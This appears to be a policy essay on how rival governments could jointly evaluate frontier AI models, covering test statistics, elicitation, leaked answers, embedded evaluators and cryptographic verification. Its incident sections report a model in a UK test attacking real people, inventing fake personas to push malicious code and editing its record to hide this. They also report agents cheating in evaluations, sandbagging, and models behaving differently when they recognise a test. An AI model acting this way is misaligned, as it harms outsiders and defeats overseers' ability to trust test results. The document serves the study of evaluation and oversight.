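A company that sells access to a closed model can change it overnight. With an open-weight model, both sides can compute a hash of the weights and confirm that they have the same file. The developer of a closed model can also publish a hash, but outsiders can't match it to the model they are querying unless they have some access to the computer that runs it.

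The same weights behave differently with different instructions, tools and filters, so the agreement has to specify these too. Testing without filters shows what a thief or an insider could do with the model, and testing with them shows what an ordinary customer could do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a largely Chinese report, recommends that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful capabilities from the risks that remain with safeguards in place. It also suggests reviewing major updates, since a result for one version may not hold for the next.

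Public benchmarks are cheap and anyone can inspect them, but the developer may have trained the model on the answers. New tasks avoid this problem but take specialists a long time to write. Who writes the tasks also affects trust. On the panel that Digital Watch covered, Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance noted that the people who build models very often also design the benchmarks. In a joint test, each government could write half the tasks, and specialists from a third country could check that every task has a solution.

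Automatic scoring leaves less to argue about than expert judgement, but it may reward an agent for cheating, for example by finding the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Both sides should keep complete logs and read at least the runs scored as successes.

### Elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. A developer that wants to release a product has little reason to try hard, and foreign testers may lack the skill or computing power.

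The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. If an agent gets into the network in 10 percent of attempts, a single attempt will usually fail. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. Testers should allow as many attempts as the attacker they are modelling would get. An attacker whose first failure would alert the defenders gets one attempt, but a thief with a copy of the weights can practise indefinitely on a replica of the network.

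The governments could require the same tools and computing budget for every model. This makes scores comparable, although the tools may suit one model better than another. Or they could let each team do its best within an agreed budget. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, but the scores also depend on the team's skill. The second option is usually better for judging danger, because an agent that fails to break into a network may still be able to do so if the testers gave up too soon, while a successful break-in proves the ability.

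The developer and the rival's testers could both test the agent, and the governments could use the higher score. A developer would then gain nothing by making a weak effort. But a rival that wants to block a product would have a reason to secretly help the agent, so the other side must be able to use the logs to reproduce any success.

Teams should report scores at several computing budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the model's limit and should say so.

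### Secret tasks and leaked answers

A high score means little if the model has already seen the answers, a problem researchers call contamination, which can happen in training or during the test. The Indian Express reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's July 2026 test retrieved benchmark answers from it.

Testers can keep a developer from training its model on the answers by using tasks the developer has never seen. But when a tester sends a task to a closed model, the developer's computers process it and can record it. The simplest protection is to use each secret task once and then replace it, which makes every test more expensive.

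Secret tasks create suspicion because the tester could choose them to produce the desired result. The tester can reduce this suspicion by publishing a hash of the tasks before the developer fixes the model version, and showing the tasks to a referee afterwards. Anyone can repeat a test that uses public tasks, so a mixture of secret and public tasks is best.

Mixing public and secret tasks also helps testers detect leaks. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of 200 public tasks and 45 percent of 200 secret ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the secret tasks may be harder. Testers can check by running an older model, trained before the public tasks appeared. If it does equally well on both sets, the newer model has probably seen the public answers.

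### How many trials are enough

Suppose a Chinese model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and an American model solves 50 of another 100. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two scores would vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the difference is 10 points, plus or minus about 14. The results fit anything from a 4-point American lead to a 24-point Chinese one, and neither government should conclude much from them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, testers need

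n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/0.1² ≈ 385 tasks for each model.

The 0.84 in this formula comes from the 80 percent chance, which statisticians call power.

Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison considerably more precise. Suppose that out of 100 shared tasks, both models solve 45, only the Chinese model solves another 15, and only the American model solves another 5. The scores are still 60 and 50, but the interval for the difference shrinks to about plus or minus 9 points and no longer includes zero. Using tasks that resemble one another makes the comparison less precise. If the 100 tasks are ten versions each of ten exercises, and results within an exercise have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 27 unrelated tasks.

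Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If an agent never attacks an outside system in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate may still be about 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would complete all 300 runs without an attack about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million runs would produce about 10,000 attacks. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 runs without an attack.

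The agreement must also settle who bears the risk of an unclear result. If the threshold is 50 percent and a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 55 percent. A permissive rule would restrict the model only if the whole interval were above the threshold, while a cautious rule would clear it only if the whole interval were below. The permissive rule gives developers a reason to run small tests, because small tests produce wide intervals that rarely lie entirely above the threshold. The cautious rule gives them a reason to run more trials.

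Testers could also get the result they want by stopping when the score looks favourable, even if they report every run truthfully. They should fix the number of runs in advance, or agree to stop once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable.

### The UK institute's July 2026 test

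A test can go wrong in ways that none of these calculations cover. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models in two simulated networks. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

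The test design was partly to blame, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed. A government could therefore cite the faulty instructions to defend the model, or the other runs to condemn it. Governments would have less to argue about if a third country had checked the tasks first.

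The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for that 21 percent rate would be about 11 to 35 percent. Because they weren't, the real uncertainty is greater, by an amount that is hard to calculate.

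UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of agents and changes to test design. Other testers have had similar trouble. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which its models got onto the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. In incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

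In a joint American and Chinese test, an agent that escaped from one country's systems might attack a company in the other. The governments should therefore agree on how to contain agents, and have their warning channel working, before the first run.

### What the replays found

The institute and Anthropic then replayed the original run from saved points. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

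The British researchers changed the summary of earlier work that the model received at the start of a replay, so that it described the target as a real person unconnected to the test. The change did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often concluded on poor grounds that the targets were simulated, but never that they were real, which suggests a bias towards whatever allowed the attack to continue.

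Any developer could excuse an embarrassing test result by saying that the model knew the scenario was not real, and these findings bear on that excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Two governments could write that advice into their test agreement, so that neither can later dismiss a failure by making this excuse. However, the evidence comes only from hacking tests, and the researchers accept that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions.

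### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. If evaluation awareness explains it, the newer models might be no safer outside a test.

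A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to settle. An old model attacks in 40 of 100 runs and a new one in 10 of 100. The new model writes that it is in a test in 70 of its runs, and it attacks in only one of those. In the other 30 runs it attacks nine times, or 30 percent of the time. Because there are so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 17 to 48 percent, so the new model may be no better than the old one when it doesn't mention a test. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

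Other results from the institute support this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. The institute also let an AI agent explore one of its closed test environments. It reported that the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

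A model that can identify its tester could behave well only for that tester. A developer might even train it to do so, much as Volkswagen installed software that recognised emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. A Chinese institute testing an American model would have to consider this possibility, as would CAISI when testing a Chinese one. As one safeguard, the developer and the foreign testers could run the same tasks separately, under conditions that look as much like ordinary use as possible. If their results differed by more than chance would explain, both sides would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

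A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its true ability. In late 2025 UK AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting this. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them, because a model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. A little extra training on correct answers restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. This training also requires more access than developers usually give outsiders.

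For now, a low score on a test for a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a high one. A government that wants a rival to believe a low score should publish how hard its testers tried, including whether they retrained the model.

### Settling disputes

The two sides should expect different scores and decide in advance how large a difference needs an explanation. If each tests the model on its own 100 tasks, a gap of 8 points may be due to chance, and they can combine the results.

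For larger gaps, the easiest first step is to have a third party rescore the same logs. If the scores still differ, each side can run the test with the other's tools and prompts. If the American team gets 60 percent and the Chinese team 35 percent, but the Chinese team reaches 58 percent with the American tools, then the gap came from elicitation and neither side has to accuse the other of lying. If the gap remains, the teams may be testing different versions of the model.

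A neutral referee can settle factual questions, such as whether an agent cheated, but neither government is likely to let a foreigner make the final decision on what it must do about a dangerous model. The agreement could instead require both sides to publish their scores and reasons by a deadline, with the stricter result applying in the meantime. Applying the stricter result protects the public but gives a rival an incentive to prolong the dispute, so the interim restriction should expire unless the objecting side produces new evidence.

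### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a similar quarrel about measurement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit. American experts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded far away. But these waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than from Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada explosions made Soviet ones look too large. The experts disagreed about how much to correct the formula.

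In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They placed cables in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cables as it spread through the rock, and the scientists used the speed at which the cables shortened to estimate the explosion's size without relying on distant seismic stations. Both countries also recorded the seismic waves, which let them compare the methods, and they exchanged figures for five earlier explosions at each site.

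The experiment gave both sides a common scale and practice in working at each other's most secret sites, though it did not show that either country had always kept the limit. In 1990 they signed a new protocol that allowed measurements of this kind for larger tests and provided for devices to keep the visitors' equipment from picking up signals about the bomb's design. The treaty finally came into force that December. Warmer relations under Gorbachev contributed a lot, but the experiment had also weakened a technical objection that hawks in Washington had used for years.

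Much of this does not carry over to AI. A model's score depends on how hard testers work to elicit its capabilities, which is not true of the size of an explosion. A model, unlike a bomb, may also recognise who is testing it. Visitors to a data centre cannot see which model is running, whereas visitors to a nuclear test know that the explosion they measured took place. A new generation of models may also make an AI test obsolete within months, while one calibration of a nuclear test site lasts for decades because the rock hardly changes.

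The part that carries over is measuring the same object together before arguing about anything secret. American and Chinese testers could each evaluate two open-weight models, one from each country, and then compare scores and exchange methods. Each side would reveal little about its models, though it would reveal something about its testing skill. The results would not describe the closed models that worry Beijing most, but the two teams have little chance of agreeing about those if they cannot agree about models that both can examine freely.

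### Proposals for joint evaluation

Governments already run joint tests with their allies. British and American testers worked together on Kimi K3, and in July 2026 the international network of institutes met in Seoul to continue work on best practice in evaluation, according to UK AISI. China did not help found that network, so a joint test with China probably needs another venue, most obviously the new US-China dialogue on AI.

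The most detailed recent proposals with Chinese support come from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator. Its AI safety programme posted two reports in November 2026, one of which, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, is dated 2025. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme for both reports.

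The 11 people in the newer report's writing group are all from the conference itself or from Chinese research institutions. The report's contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and the French nonprofit SaferAI, but nobody from the leading American developers. The report does not officially represent the Chinese government, but people from a Chinese government research academy contributed, so Beijing probably would not reject its ideas about testing outright.

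The World Internet Conference recommends common protocols covering risk categories, test conditions and the presentation of results. Countries would then work together to develop benchmarks and datasets and to carry out red teaming under controlled conditions, with specialists trying to make a model misbehave. Later they might explore mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's result without repeating the test. The proposals leave out military AI and do not assign the work to particular countries or set a number of trials.

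The 2025 report is mainly about building a global system around the United Nations, and it criticises export controls and "technological blockades". American officials may see that criticism as a reason to ignore both reports, but the newer one deserves their attention because it puts the work in a sensible order. Neither government would have to believe the other to exchange methods or test an open-weight model together. Mutual recognition would require that trust, so it should wait until each side has repeated several of the other's tests and found roughly the same result.

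## Giving outside evaluators access without exposing secrets

Open-weight models suit a first joint test, but the strongest models are closed, and outsiders can test them only as far as their developers allow. Wider access lets an evaluator support stronger claims about the model and the company, but it also risks exposing more secrets to competitors and foreign intelligence services.

### What each level of access supports

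An evaluator with query access uses the finished product as a customer would. The evaluator can prove that the product gives dangerous help, or that its filters stopped a particular set of attacks, but can't rule out abilities that the filters hide. The developer sees every question the evaluator sends and reveals little except answers, which the evaluator could use to train another model (distillation).

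Testers who work with the safeguards off can also support claims about what a thief could do with the model, but they have access to a more dangerous model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two incidents partly to a failure of operational security. The company responded by improving its containment and monitoring and by drawing up practices for third-party evaluators.

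Evaluators can learn little about how a company behaves from queries, so they need internal records, such as incident reports, monitoring logs and scores for unreleased models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, the company provided unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review in 2026, METR used a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report.

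Outside evaluators who see a company's private records can catch a misleading public statement. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But the company chooses which records to hand over, and METR has acknowledged that its review methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game them.

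Evaluators who have a model's weights can retrain it to bring out hidden abilities and study its internal workings. But the weights are also the most valuable thing a developer could lose, because anyone who copies them can keep the model permanently. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 they stole a METR access key for public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce the risk by letting evaluators use the weights only on its own computers, where it can record every command.

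An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access inside a company and can support claims about the company's conduct over time. No outsider saw the original date of the training run that Anthropic postponed, but an embedded evaluator could have. Embedded evaluators also learn about research methods and future products, and companies worry that the evaluators could take this knowledge to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

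A higher level of access does not replace the lower ones. Testers with the weights may know nothing about how the company monitors its agents, and embedded evaluators may have no time to run tests.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader who cannot see the evidence needs to know how much an evaluator was able to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

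| Level | What it would take | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An audit mainly of a particular AI system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
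| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and new methods of secure access that researchers still have to develop and try out | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A government that suspects a rival of deceit would want AAL-4, but for now it can only get an audit designed for customers, investors and insurers, who mostly worry about carelessness and exaggeration. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is probably closest to AAL-2.

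Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's compute allocation, governance records and internal-only models, as well as its products. An audit conclusion should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, which may happen within days of a change to a model. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from an AI company. Standard terms would keep companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and a body modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms would oversee the auditors.

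Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. The proposed levels are still useful to a foreign government, because it can ask an auditor who claims AAL-2 exactly which of the company's statements the auditor took on trust.

### The turn to embedded evaluators

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would admit a team of embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and check that the company kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Beijing attacked this last step. Amodei considers the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow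 down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware). *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) reported that OpenAI had promised a similar approach.

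On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
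2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord has no penalties, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could comply after audits of very different depth. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

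A foreign government can learn something from the accord by watching which companies name an auditor and whether they let it publish.

In his November essay, Amodei argued for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, agrees on that point. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the safety standard that Anthropic offers as an example "woefully inadequate".

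Legislation would do the most to strengthen outside evaluators' position, because it could give them a right to access. At present they need a company's invitation, and a company that dislikes their findings can decline to invite them back.

### Who has started work, and on what terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators for a first phase, and their reports were still to come, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

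| Evaluator and company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal access. They publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow access. Anthropic must approve publication |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests, attempts to make models misbehave, and safeguards | An early stage, with fewer rights than METR |
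| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring | Focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of interventions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access to evaluations from the later stages of training |
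| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

METR's employee-level access to Anthropic still excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that a confidentiality wall separates the six evaluators at Anthropic from their METR colleagues. This matters because METR also works inside OpenAI.

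These terms are better than those of a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The researchers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the company then acted on them.

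Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs noted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. METR would struggle to send many more people because it has had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

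### Believing an evaluator that the company chose

A Chinese official has several reasons to doubt a METR report. METR is American, UK AISI is among its donors, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. The official may also wonder whether an American evaluator would publish a finding that its own government wanted to keep secret.

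METR's record provides some evidence of independence. It criticised Anthropic's public risk report in the month when the company planned to sell shares to the public. METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is weaker evidence of independence, because investors may have welcomed it. Redactions kept readers from checking the finding, and METR estimated that the true figure was between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

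Accenture will be harder to defend abroad as an independent evaluator. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a general interest in AI looking safe.

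American officials would ask the same questions about an evaluator from one of CnAISDA's member institutions. The two governments could borrow a method from commercial arbitration, in which each side lists acceptable candidates and they choose from the names on both lists. An evaluator from a third country, paid from a fund to which every company contributes, would have the best chance of being chosen.

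Neither government is likely to admit the other's staff as evaluators. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, so an American company might need a licence before a Chinese evaluator could open a file. More modestly, the rival government could send written questions to an evaluator who already has access. The evaluator would answer "yes", "no" or "the company would not let me find out", and frequent use of the third answer would also be informative.

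### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

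The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

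Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they haven't seen the investigation or the messages to METR. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, its other employees may now say less to evaluators, so foreign readers should give interviews with them less weight until the rules are clear. Five days after the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A contract could go further by listing what employees may tell an evaluator and requiring the company to send complaints about disclosure to someone outside it before disciplining anyone.

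### Testing a model without revealing it

Some claims can be checked without a trusted visitor. Suppose a Chinese institute has 200 secret questions about attacking power grids and wants to know how many a closed American model can answer. The company that owns the model won't share its weights with the institute, which won't reveal its questions either.

They could use a computer in Singapore with a sealed environment, an area of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a statement of which program is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The exchange might go as follows, with hashes shortened to four characters:

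1. The two sides agree on a test program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and reports only the total. Each side reads the code, computes its hash and gets 7c1e.
2. The company sends the institute 3f9a, a hash of the weights combined with a random number. The institute sends the company b204, a hash of the questions, the correct answers and another random number. Neither side can now change its file unnoticed.
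3. Each side sends the computer a new random number. The computer returns an attestation that program 7c1e is running in the sealed environment. The attestation repeats both new numbers, which shows that it is not an old recording, and includes an encryption key that the program has just created.
4. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The company then encrypts the weights with the program's key and sends them, and the institute does the same with its questions.
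5. Inside the sealed environment, the program decrypts both files and recomputes their hashes. It stops if they do not match 3f9a and b204.
6. The program runs the test and sends both sides the same signed result: model 3f9a answered 124 of the 200 questions in set b204. It then erases both files.

The result reveals very little. A score between 0 and 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7, bits of information, while the weights of a large model contain trillions of bits. Repeated runs are riskier. An institute that could submit one question at a time would learn the model's answer to each, and a company that kept submitting altered models could work out what the questions were about. The agreement should limit the number of runs and set a minimum number of questions per run.

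Secrecy also makes the test worse. Nobody reads the answers, so nobody notices if the grading program rewards a wrong one or an agent finds a way to cheat. Testers cannot adjust their prompts after seeing how the model fails, so elicitation will be weak. The two sides could agree on a referee to read the logs inside the sealed environment, but they would then have to trust a person again.

They also have to trust the chip. American companies design most of the processors that offer these features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied. Later that year academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent server processors. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine,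 so guards and cameras would matter as much as the cryptography. Running the test on both an American and a Chinese chip would expose a forged score, but either chip could then leak the secrets.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks a friend whether he swapped them. If the friend were guessing, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

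Anthropic applied the idea to language models in FlashProve, a prototype it released on 2 November 2026. The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a hash. It can then produce a proof for each reply that the committed model generated that reply. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights or having to trust a special chip.

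Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports how FlashProve performed on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 chip then handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Overall, proving used 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. An earlier system, VerInf, was far slower, taking 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

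At these speeds, a short test is practical. If each of 200 multiple-choice questions fills a request of 1,024 tokens, one chip could prove all the answers in about half an hour, and the institute could check the proofs in under an hour. But a hacking test with 100 tasks, 20 attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt would involve two billion tokens. Even if FlashProve kept its speed on long tasks, the proofs would take one chip about 210 days, and checking them would take a single computer more than a year.

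Spot checks would reduce the work. The company would record all the replies first, and the institute would then choose some at random and ask for proofs. If the company had used a different model for one reply in ten, 30 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^30).

FlashProve cannot yet handle long tasks because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the company can read the questions. It also covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred output, and none matched it at every position. A company would therefore have to run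 its product in an unusual way before a proof could cover what customers receive.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A correct signature or proof establishes which file produced an answer, but not whether the questions were good, whether the model was trying, or whether it would behave the same way outside a test. A model that recognises a test from the wording of the questions can also do so inside a sealed environment. Signatures and proofs also do not show how the company trained the model, or what the model could do with better tools or a little more training.

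The largest gap is that the company chooses which file to commit to. It could submit last year's model and keep a stronger one for its own researchers, and every step in the Singapore exchange would still succeed. An embedded evaluator could help by confirming that 3f9a belongs to the company's strongest model. The institute would then have to trust the evaluator about one fact instead of a whole report. But an evaluator can only vouch for models the company lets it find, so a government worried about a secret project would also want an independent account of what the company's chips were doing.

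## What government tests of AI models have shown so far

Governments have already tested other countries' AI models without being invited to. Since September 2025, the American institute CAISI has published at least five assessments of Chinese models, one jointly with Britain's AISI. Since late 2024, institutes from friendly countries have also tested models together to check whether their methods give consistent results.

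Outside tests matter because Chinese companies publish few of their own. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, found a published safety result for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and only nine of those 31 had one by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested more models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

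### American tests of Chinese models

| Chinese model and date of report | Main models in the comparison | Capability benchmarks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 13 of the report's 19 benchmarks | The best American model led on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, older DeepSeek models | 8 | The best Chinese model so far, but behind in hacking and software |
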